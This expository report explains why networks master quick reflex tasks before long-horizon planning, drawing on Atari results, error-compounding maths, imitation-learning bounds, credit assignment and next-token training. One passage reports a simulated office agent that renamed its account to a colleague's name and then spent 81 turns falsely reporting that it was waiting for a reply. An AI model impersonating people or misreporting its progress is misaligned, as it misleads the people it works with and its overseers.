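# Why Long-Term Planning and Goal Formation Differ from Quick-Reflex Tasks in Neural Networks

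## What counts as a reflex, a plan and a goal

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes using examples or trial and error. Networks learned to give fast, single-step answers, such as the name of the object in a photograph, years before they could complete tasks with many interdependent steps. Choosing a goal seems to be a third kind of problem. These differences are hard to explain, partly because "planning", "goal" and "long" each have more than one meaning.

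Atari video games are the best-known example of the gap between quick-reflex tasks and long-term planning. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a network that learned to play from only the screen image and the score. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) lists its raw scores. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, random play scored 1.7 points, a human professional 31.8 and the network 401.2. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a character climbs through underground rooms full of traps, the human scored 4,366.7, while random play and the network both scored zero. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains the usual scale for such comparisons, which sets random play at 0% and the human tester at 100%. On that scale, the network reached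 about 1,327% in Breakout and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge.

In Breakout, the last few frames show where the ball is heading, and points arrive soon after a good paddle move. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player first scores by getting a key. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, count about 70 decisions on the way to it. A network that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never completes such a sequence, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

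By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 could outscore the average human at Montezuma's Revenge, with 9,352 points against 4,753 (*Agent57*, 2020). Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues then reached 43,791 in *First return, then explore* (2020). With some added knowledge of the game, such as room numbers and keys, their method averaged 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Their program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one by restoring a saved state of the game, and explores from there with random moves. A second stage trains a network on the best routes.

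That exploration stage involves no looking ahead. MuZero, a DeepMind system that searches ahead through possible moves, still has a score of zero for Montezuma's Revenge in the *Agent57* score table. This is probably because its search is guided by predicted reward, and a program that has never scored has not learned to predict any. So the game, which became known for exposing a lack of foresight, was at least as much a test of whether a program could find a goal worth pursuing. It remains hard without saved states. Lintunen and Machado report that agents learning from a single continuous stream of play still struggle on the ten most difficult Atari games.

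### From a single pass to an agent

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In the 2015 Atari network, the input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three layers of image filters and a layer of 512 units turned these into a score for each joystick action, and the program usually took the action with the highest score. A rule like this for choosing an action in each situation is called a policy. A reflex task can be answered in one quick step from the present input, without working through future steps. The Atari game Breakout is close to being a long series of reflex tasks.

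Each number in that output layer, however, estimates the total future score that would follow from an action. A reflex can therefore contain foresight, in the sense that training has already condensed many past outcomes into it. This report uses "planning" more narrowly, to mean choosing an action now by working out what it and later actions would lead to. The distinction is about how the network chooses an action, so a good reflex may still outperform a bad plan.

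Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to reward become more likely. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a game played from the opening screen to the last lost life, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as it can over the episode. When the reward comes late, the learner has to work out which of many earlier actions caused the success or failure, which is called the credit assignment problem. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward given only on arrival is sparse, because the robot must first take many correct actions. A reward for getting closer is denser but can lead the robot into a dead end on the shortest line to the machine.

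Language models are usually trained first on next-token prediction, which adjusts the network to predict each token (usually a word or part of one) from the text before it. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning. To write, the model makes one forward pass, adds the resulting token to the text, and makes another pass over the longer text.

This loop lets a network plan through a chain of reflexes. In the puzzle Sokoban, a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so one push into a corner can lose the game. The Sokoban prompt in *MAGE* (2026) instructs a language model to reason in writing before it moves, by noting where the boxes and targets are, planning a path, and avoiding corners and walls. Suppose the model writes that pushing the box left would leave it in a corner. Working that out takes little more than a reflex, but every later pass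 can read the answer in the text. The model can then write down a second candidate move, follow it a few steps further, and compare the two before committing. Researchers call such intermediate steps visible reasoning, or chain of thought. The text serves as working memory, and the number of steps the model can take before acting no longer depends on the number of layers in the network.

Writing out its reasoning lets a model plan but does not guarantee that it will. It can write a fluent plan and then ignore it, or write a plan whose predictions are wrong. A model that writes no steps may still plan, since a large network might look ahead inside a single pass, and only studies of the network's internals can settle whether it does.

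Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents at a workshop as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). The model writes a command, and the software around it, which researchers call a harness, runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the result and writes the next command. An agent can therefore work without a complete plan, by trying something and revising its approach based on the result.

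How the harness divides up the decisions greatly affects performance. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), the language model GPT-6 Luna played Pac-Man with no spare lives and a limit of 512 game steps. When it chose single moves, it cleared the maze in none of 50 games, whether it saw an image or a text version. When a harness let it choose whole routes instead, it cleared 10 of 50 games from images and 14 of 50 from text. The model was the same throughout, so its weights alone cannot explain the difference, and part of the improvement came from the software that turned routes into moves. Lintunen and Machado's agent learns its own multi-step skills, which similarly reduce the 70 decisions before the first key in Montezuma's Revenge to a handful.

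In reinforcement learning, the designer's reward fixes that agent's final goal, but reward alone does not identify the ladder or the rope as a useful subgoal. Designers have often supplied such subgoals by hand. Lintunen and Machado object that this assumes what the agent should discover. Goal formation means choosing what to aim for, including subgoals, when the task does not specify it. Choosing a subgoal that serves a known final goal is more modest than choosing the final goal itself. Some goal formation already happens in ordinary software. Willison left "set by a user" out of his definition of an agent because one language model now often sets the goal for another.

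### Length, dependence and definition

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, distinguishes three senses of "long". A long-horizon task takes many sequential decisions. A long-context model can attend to a great deal of text in one pass. A system with long-term memory keeps information from one step or session to the next. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a harness can help a model with a short context complete a long task by summarising earlier steps, and a model with a very long context can start every session with no information from previous ones.

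Counting decisions is also an unreliable way to identify a long-horizon task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only two actions, the ones that mattered, changed anything outside the agent. A long run can also be a symptom of failure, since repeated mistakes may stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Wang and colleagues therefore reserve "long-horizon" for tasks whose outcome depends on retaining state, tracking dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions.

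Horizon here means the number of dependent steps between a decision and the result that shows whether the decision was right. A task can have thousands of steps and still have a horizon of one, if the result of each decision is clear after one step.

A separate scale measures how well defined a task is. In the classic account, *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed the requirements people had set for a well-structured problem. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. A single representation must be able to include the starting point, the goal, every state in between, the permitted moves and any knowledge the solver may acquire. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation must predict the effects accurately. All of this must take only a practicable amount of computation.

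Almost no problem meets all the conditions for being well structured. Even proving a theorem in formal logic can fall short, although a program can check the proof, because the solver may need an analogy or a model from outside the original formalism, which means the representation was incomplete. Chess has a best move in principle, but players must settle for an approximate judgement and revise it after every reply. Designing a house fails nearly every condition, because the client states only a few needs and a budget, and most of the requirements occur to the architect as the work proceeds. At any given moment, however, the architect is working on a definite problem, such as designing a heating system that must hold 70 degrees. Simon called this kind of work "well structured in the small" but ill structured in the large.

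Simon concluded that no real boundary separates the two kinds of problem, and that AI would need no new kind of mechanism to handle both. A solver could alternate between working on a definite subproblem and recalling new constraints from a large memory. Today's agents, which draw on what they learned from text and on what their tools return, look rather like this scheme. But Simon was thinking of programs that people write, which can start work on a problem without a score. A network has to learn from some signal, and reinforcement learning in particular needs a usable test of success, the first item on his list. A problem that a solver could handle may therefore still provide very little signal for training one.

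Most tasks fall somewhere between bounded and open-ended. A bounded task has a stated goal, known limits and a clear test of success. In an open-ended task, whoever does it has to work out some of these. A task's length has little to do with how open-ended it is, as four examples show.

| Task | Length | Dependence between steps | Goal and test | When the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball | Seconds | Each movement corrects the last | Clear | Almost at once |
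| Renaming 100 files to a given pattern | 100 operations | Almost none | Clear, and a script can check it | After each file |
| Proving a stated theorem | Hours to years | Strong: a false lemma ruins whatever rests on it | Clear, and a proof checker can apply it | Often only when the proof is complete |
| Choosing a research direction | Perhaps an afternoon to choose, years to follow | Strong | Partly left to the chooser | Years later, if ever |

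Renaming the files takes the most operations but is the least demanding of the four tasks. Choosing a research direction may take less time than renaming a large archive by hand, but it has by far the longest horizon. Proving the theorem combines a long horizon with a perfect test, so progress on proofs can show how networks handle length and dependence when the goal is beyond dispute. It shows much less about how well they can judge which theorems are worth proving.

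### Two early ways of drawing the line

Before anyone measured the difference systematically, people who built AI systems classified tasks by how long they take a person. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, Ng (2016), who then led AI work at Baidu, gave executives the rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. He observed that nearly all recent progress came from systems that take an input and quickly produce a simple response. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. He added that such tasks are often part of a larger process, and that working out how they connect to the rest of it is also important.

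That caveat matters more than the rule, because whether a task passes the one-second test depends on how one divides it. A practised player of Montezuma's Revenge probably spends less than a second on most single jumps, but the 2015 network scored nothing in the game.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo replaced this single threshold with a sliding scale. He proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. One-second tasks include recognising objects and answering trivia. One-hour tasks include problem sets and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and one-month tasks include founding a startup or writing a new operating system. Ngo rated the systems of the time as one-second AGIs that were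 close to becoming one-minute AGIs, and thought one-hour AGIs were a couple of years away.

Ngo also explained why length itself makes tasks harder for models. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for people, although evolution presumably selected strongly for it. The longer an episode runs, the further a model gets from the situations it met in training. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and real time, so developers collect fewer examples. Ngo thought that projects longer than a year can almost always be divided into parts that people can do without understanding the whole, which is close to Simon's view of the architect.

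His scale is easy to apply, but it has one large drawback, because expert time combines length, dependence and definition into a single number. Renaming 100 files by hand takes a person about 17 minutes at ten seconds a file. A hard chess position or an awkward letter to a client could take just as long, and there is no reason to expect all three tasks to be equally difficult for one system. The same caution applies to the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation group METR later based on human completion times. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually half.

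The rest of the evidence bears on three questions. The first is whether length itself makes a task hard for a network, or whether long tasks mostly go wrong because the goal is unclear and the feedback slow. The second is whether today's training rewards planning far ahead. The third is how well people plan, which matters because nearly all these comparisons use people as the standard.

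## What mathematics says about long tasks and training objectives

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and mistakes can't be repaired. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. This falls to one half at about 69 steps when p is 99%, and at about 693 steps when p is 99.9%. The number of steps at which the chance of success is one half is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can take on tasks ten times as long. If the whole task has to succeed 99 times in 100 instead of half the time, an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right can manage only about ten steps.

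### Errors and repairs

Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, has used this formula to argue against autoregressive language models, which write each token from the ones before it. He argues that if any one token has probability e of taking the answer outside the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. In posts collected on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a real solution would require models that are not autoregressive. In September 2025 he was still telling a seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

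Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. But errors in real systems may not be independent or permanent. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, recounted in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Fridman asked whether the process might instead correct itself.

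The length of current agent runs suggests that language models often repair their mistakes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, cites a setup in which coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the model had written all those tokens and couldn't fix any errors, it could make only about one fatal error per 190,000 tokens and still finish half its tasks. Language models make mistakes more often than that. They misname a file or call a tool incorrectly, then read the error message and try again. Many other mistakes, such as a clumsy phrase in a comment, don't affect the result.

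An agent can fix errors as it makes them or return to an earlier point and try again, and the second kind of repair can help much more. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but immediately fixes nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%. The task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, but success still falls exponentially with length. Now suppose the agent can also check its work at intermediate points and restart from the last good one. On a 690-step task at 99% per step, an agent with a single check at the end needs about 1,000 complete attempts on average, or about 700,000 steps. With a reliable check every 69 steps, it needs about two attempts at each of ten stretches, or about 1,400 steps. The checks reduce the horizon from 690 steps to 69 without shortening the task.

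Someone proving a theorem is in this situation if each lemma can be checked separately, but not if they learn only at the end that the whole approach was wrong. Repair also depends on noticing the error, which the office agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" failed to do. So pⁿ models long tasks reasonably well when there is no intermediate feedback, but poorly when there is plenty. Analysts have fitted a similar constant-failure-rate model to METR's data, measuring task length in human working time instead of steps.

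### How an imitator drifts

Next-token prediction is a form of imitation, since the network learns to continue a text as its author did. Researchers who trained robots and driving programs to copy experts studied how errors grow long before language models became common. In their basic method, behaviour cloning, they record which action the expert took in each situation and train a network to predict it.

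*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the imitator's total loss can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task. The imitator has practised only in situations the expert reached. One wrong turn of the wheel puts the car somewhere the expert never went, where the imitator is more likely to err again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step and H the horizon. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and an imitator that never gets back on track then loses all remaining H − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most about εH², capped at H because there are only H steps to lose.

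With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an imitator that never recovers from a mistake loses on average 4.9 steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the loss. An imitator that recovered immediately would lose 0.1 steps out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200.

One remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert label the situations it gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced an algorithm of this kind, DAgger, and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. With DAgger, mistakes grow only in proportion to the horizon, provided that no single wrong action does much damage if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This condition holds when driving on an empty road, but in Sokoban a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and the guarantee is then no better than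 before.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain imitation works better than the older analysis suggested. Ross and Bagnell's bound applies to a learner that minimises the number of wrong actions. Foster and colleagues instead studied the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the expert's action. The sum of these losses over a run is the negative log-probability of the entire run, so the network is in effect fitting whole runs.

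Their bounds below assume an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and they leave out constant factors. n is the number of expert runs in the training data, N measures the number of candidate policies, and R is an upper limit on the total reward.

| | One policy shared by all steps | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R log N / n | HR log N / n |
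| Up to 1 point per step | H log N / n | H² log N / n |

In the top-left cell, loss does not depend on the horizon H. This case is also the closest to a language model, which reuses the same weights at every token, when the model is judged on whether its final answer is right. In the row below, loss grows with H only because there is more reward to lose. Experiments by Foster and colleagues were consistent with these results. When they lengthened a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's loss, measured on a scale that did not depend on length, stayed level or fell slightly. In simplified language-generation tests, performance was largely independent of length, though the pattern was less clear.

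This is consistent with the compounding formula. For the chance of failing somewhere in a run to stay at 10%, the error rate per step must be about 0.1% for runs of 100 steps and 0.01% for runs of 1,000. Longer expert runs give the learner more steps to learn from, which can lower the error rate per step fast enough to offset the risk added by the extra length. But the data must include expert runs as long as the task, and a month-long record of expert work is much harder to get than an hour-long one.

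The theorem has two other conditions that matter for text. Its cleanest form assumes a deterministic expert, but human writers might continue the same page in many ways. For such variable experts, quadratic growth can return when reward accrues at every step, unless the task is forgiving in roughly the sense above. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the network reproduces the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when no setting does, which is surely the normal case for a network trained on the internet.

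Errors can grow with sequence length when no available network matches the true source exactly. Suppose the best available network differs from the source by a small amount, ε², on a standard scale for comparing distributions over whole sequences. Next-token prediction can then settle on a network that differs by an amount of order ε²H, where H is the sequence length. Even if a nearly perfect network is available, the one that training selects may be useless once H is close to 1/ε². Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any objective that adds up separate losses for each token faces growth of this order in the worst case. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the known method for doing so requires an impractical amount of computation. Nobody has shown how close ordinary text comes to these worst cases. The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning that scores the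 whole run, but that approach has other difficulties.

### Rewards that arrive late

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards. The designer picks a factor γ slightly below 1, and a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its value. Discounting keeps totals finite and reduces noise, because the score for an action depends less on later luck. It also makes the agent short-sighted. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away keeps half its weight and a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.66%. An agent trained this way should prefer one point now to 100 points 500 steps later.

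*Exploring Long-Horizon Reasoning with Deep RL in Combinatorially Hard Tasks* describes robot tasks where the best choices depend on effects thousands of steps later. The tasks were designed to be solvable without special exploration, to separate long-range reasoning from the problem of finding any reward. Standard methods still often neglected long-term effects, which the abstract attributes to discounting. Raising the discount factor γ to 0.9999 lets a reward 500 steps away keep 95% of its weight, but chance in many more later events then affects each action's score.

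Reinforcement learning for language models, by contrast, often gives early and late decisions equal credit. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. As Zhang explains, it then applies the same adjustment to every token in the attempt, so a decision made 100,000 tokens before the end gets as much credit as the last word. This rewards far-sighted choices, but it also rewards everything else in a successful attempt. In Zhang's example of a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

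Averaging over runs eventually separates the useful actions from the rest, but it can take a very large number of them. Suppose one early decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. With about 200 runs that include the decision and 200 that don't, the expected difference in success rates would be twice its standard error. If the decision raises the chance only from 50% to 51%, reaching the same ratio takes about 20,000 runs of each kind. An effect one tenth as large requires a hundred times as much data, and in a task with many decisions, most of the decisions probably have small effects.

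A more direct method is to return to the exact situation before the decision, try an alternative, and compare the results. Zhang proves that, under suitable conditions, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect. The method requires restoring a saved state, as Ecoffet and colleagues did in Montezuma's Revenge, but this is often impossible for agents that send emails or change live databases. Text records are a poor substitute. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, and every recorded run succeeds. The records are consistent with the first action being better and with it being worse, so even unlimited such records could not show which is true.

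Zhang's survey counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main purpose is to improve credit assignment in language-model training. So many proposals in under three years suggest that the problem is pressing and still unsolved.

### When length costs little

Another result in reinforcement learning theory seems to point the other way. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies "tabular" problems, which have a finite list of situations and actions, so a program can keep a separate record for each pair. To compare short and long tasks fairly, Wang and colleagues capped the total reward of an episode at 1 and counted how many episodes a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. Two other researchers had conjectured in 2018 that this number must grow at least as fast as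 some power of the horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode. Wang and colleagues proved that it need grow no faster than a power of the horizon's logarithm. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 raises their bound less than eightfold.

A later paper, *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), removed the horizon from the count completely, but its count grows much faster with the number of situations and actions.

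This is surprising because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with length. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives that growth as the reason long horizons are hard. With only four choices at each of the 70 decisions before the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, there are about 10⁴² sequences. But a tabular learner does not have to try them all. Once it has seen what happens when it turns left in a certain room, it can use that knowledge whenever it returns to the room, at step 3 or step 300. The algorithm therefore builds simulated episodes from recorded steps and plays a new episode only when it has recorded too few of them.

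The finding that longer tasks need few extra attempts therefore depends on situations recurring and on there being few of them. Doubling the number of situations raises the 2020 bound roughly 32-fold. An agent working on a large program is almost never in exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge which past situations were similar enough to be useful, and the theorem does not cover that judgement. The result also counts episodes rather than steps, and a thousand episodes of 10,000 steps still require running a hundred times as many steps as a thousand episodes of 100. Within these limits, the result shows that length alone does not greatly increase the number of attempts needed to learn.

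If length is not the cause, feedback may be, but the theory is more divided on this point. Outcome supervision gives the learner one score at the end, while process supervision scores every step. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a learner that sees only the final answer has to search for the step that went wrong, so process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for chains of 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for chains of 100. Both figures match n/ln(n), where n is the number of steps, so the advantage grows almost in proportion to length.

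Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, are more optimistic about final scores. Their method fits a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from the totals on enough receipts, as long as the items appeared in varied combinations. They prove that with good coverage, meaning that the data include the relevant situations and actions often enough, outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors could still make a large practical difference, since in their bound doubling the horizon can mean eight times as much data for the same accuracy.

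When the learner has to collect its own data, the difference can be far greater. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step problem where the reward depends on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs a number of episodes that grows roughly with d². If it sees only the total reward, the number grows exponentially with d. Missing feedback can therefore make a task intractable even when it is short. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards in a broad class of better-behaved problems, so the two-step example shows that such failures are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

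### How much one episode can teach

Information theory gives another way to compare training objectives. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass/fail reward has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit however long the episode was, and less when one result is more likely than the other.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worked through this comparison in *bits per sample* (2025). In next-token prediction, a model that has to continue "The sky is" learns that the right word was "blue". In reinforcement learning, a model that guesses "halcyon" learns only that this was wrong, and has to guess again from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. If the model assigns probability p to the right answer, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits, while a pass/fail verdict provides on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p)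 log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |

The two columns are not exactly comparable, because the first measures the surprise when one particular answer proves correct, while the second is an average over passes and failures. If there were only two possible answers, a model told that its answer was wrong could infer the right one, and the two objectives would be equally informative. With 100,000 possible tokens, or a vast number of possible programs, the objectives do differ in how informative they are, because learning that one answer is wrong leaves many others possible.

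Low pass rates also make learning erratic. If a model passes 1% of the time and makes 32 attempts at each problem, all 32 will fail on about 72% of problems. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so the model learns nothing from those problems. Patel infers that reinforcement learning works best near a 50% pass rate. Self-play may have been so productive in games because an opponent of similar strength keeps the win rate near 50%.

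Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, included episode length in the comparison in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimated that next-token prediction provides at most about 16 bits per token at the start of training and about 3 for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning episode of over 10,000 tokens provides less than one bit, or under 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on the hardest tasks of the time, he guessed that an episode took a million tokens, so each token provided less than a millionth of a bit. He concluded that the shift to reinforcement learning had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

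Ord cautioned that these figures are ceilings and that a model may extract far less from either source. He also noted that scores for partial success can raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning, and that information varies in value, since whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Patel likewise conceded that the few bits from reinforcement learning are very valuable. Ord's best guess was that the shortage of information would limit breadth, so models would become excellent at the tasks they trained on and improve less elsewhere.

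The most detailed reply is the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), whose author had at first accepted reasoning like Ord's. The post notes that reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely doing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, sometimes with clear gains after ten, while next-token prediction achieves almost nothing in ten steps. It suggests this is because a pass/fail bit is entirely about success, whereas most of what next-token prediction teaches is irrelevant to the task and acts as noise. According to the post, training a model to predict every token in its own successful runs works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it supplies far more bits.

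The information bound limits how much the reward can convey, but not how much a model's behaviour can change as a result. If pretraining has left a model able to check its work or to skip checking, a few bits can be enough to select the better habit, which then affects every later task. *sft v rl* (2025) estimates that training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Even a minimal add-on to a language model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to store that much.

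The same reply accepts half of the original argument, agreeing that reinforcement learning can refine abilities close to what a model already does but cannot teach language from scratch, because that takes too many bits of information. Developers therefore add a "mid-training" stage, in which a model learns by next-token prediction from examples of the behaviour they want, until it succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative. This also explains much of the contrast with the 2015 Atari network, which had no pretraining to build on.

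How steeply the cost rises with task length is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to a related essay by Ord, notes that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. But if the only feedback is a single judgment at the end, the information per token is inversely proportional to the length of the episode, regardless of other costs. Partial scores and intermediate checks are the obvious ways around this, and they are easy to provide for a program with many tests but hard to provide for a research direction.

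### Whether next-token prediction can teach planning

Next-token prediction can train more than reflexes, according to the standard argument, even though it scores one token at a time. The argument uses the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore reproduce any source of text exactly, and if the source plans, the predictor would appear to plan too.

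The defence can go further. Suppose a writer has one of several plans g in mind. The best prediction of the next token is then a weighted sum over the plans:

P(next | text so far) = Σ P(g | text so far) × P(next | text so far, g)

To predict text well, a model has to act as though it were inferring the writer's plan and working out what someone with that plan would write next. The early chapters of a detective novel, for example, contain details that make sense only given the ending, so a model that could anticipate endings would predict those details better. Adam Brown, a physicist and Google researcher, made a broader version of this argument in a debate with LeCun, reported by The Decoder. He compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule about leaving offspring produced complex abilities.

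However, the formula describes an ideal predictor, and a real one can come close to its accuracy without modelling plans. Grammar, topic and the last few sentences largely determine most tokens, so only a small part of the training incentive comes from modelling the writer's plan. A perfect predictor would also reproduce bad planning as faithfully as good planning. Published text often omits the planning, too. A textbook proof, for example, seldom includes the failed attempts that came before it.

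Training gives language models a direct incentive to prepare for tokens beyond the next one. In a transformer, the standard design for these models, the computation at each position can use the results of computation at earlier positions. When the network predicts token 50 badly, the correction therefore also reaches the computation it performed at token 10. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes corrections from a token's error to the computation at its own position from corrections that reach earlier positions. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 corrections of the first kind and 499,500 of the second, but these counts don't measure the size of the corrections, and many of the second kind may be tiny.

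Wu and colleagues describe two ways in which earlier computation could be useful later. In "pre-caching", the network computes something that doesn't help with the current token but will be needed later. In "breadcrumbs", it computes only what the current token requires, and this happens to help with later tokens too. Only pre-caching involves any sacrifice for the future. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, but experiments that cut off the training corrections reaching back from later tokens can measure the difference.

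Even pre-caching doesn't meet the earlier definition of planning. During next-token training, the network reads a fixed human text, a practice called teacher forcing. Whatever it predicts for token 10, it receives the true token 10 before predicting token 11. Training can reward the network for storing information that will help later, but never for choosing a word because of how it affects the text that follows. The network may still learn to make such choices by copying people who made them.

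Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict each token accurately. They think LeCun's compounding argument misses this deeper problem because it assumes that the model has learned to do so and only makes errors in execution. In that case, a surrounding program could detect errors and backtrack. Suppose, however, that the answer is a route through a network of paths that branch only at the starting point. During training, once the model has been shown the correct first turn, it can get every later one right by following the only path available. Only the first turn requires looking ahead, and the model has to learn it without help from the rest of the route, which the easy method already predicts. Models failed on a simple task of this kind, and no surrounding program can recover a plan that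 the model never learned.

This is consistent with the chain rule, which guarantees only that a suitable predictor exists, not that training will find it. The objection is also weaker for text that spells out the writer's search before the answer, because the model is then trained to predict each step of the search.

Unlike teacher forcing, reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to choose tokens for their later effects. The model's own tokens determine what it reads next, so a choice can get credit for success a thousand steps later, although that credit is noisy. This incentive normally ends with the episode. If training stops scoring a software agent once its tests pass, the agent has no direct incentive to write code that will be easy to maintain a year later, unless the tests or a reviewer's score serve as a proxy for maintainability. Experiments are needed to determine whether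 systems trained this way acquire goals that extend beyond the episode.

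## Experiments that change how networks are trained

Researchers can find out what a training objective teaches by changing the objective while keeping the task the same. Bachmann and Nagarajan did this with the branching-route puzzle described above, which they deliberately kept easy so that any failure would come from the training.

### One hard step and several easy ones

One task uses a star-shaped graph with five arms. The start is in the middle, and each arm is a chain of four more points. Every point has a random number as its name. The network reads a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring points, followed by the names of the start and of a target at the tip of one arm. It then has to write the path from the start to the target.

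Only the first step involves a choice. A solver could follow all five arms outward to see which one reaches the target, or trace the only path back from the target and then write it in reverse.

Because teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier points, the network can find each later point by looking up the previous one in the list of links, without using the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues.

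Once the network uses the cheat, it can learn to plan only from the first point. To get that point right, it must trace every link back from the target. If it gets one link wrong, its answer is no better than a guess, so partial progress doesn't improve its accuracy. With ten candidate operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to search. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the cheat fits the extra examples too.

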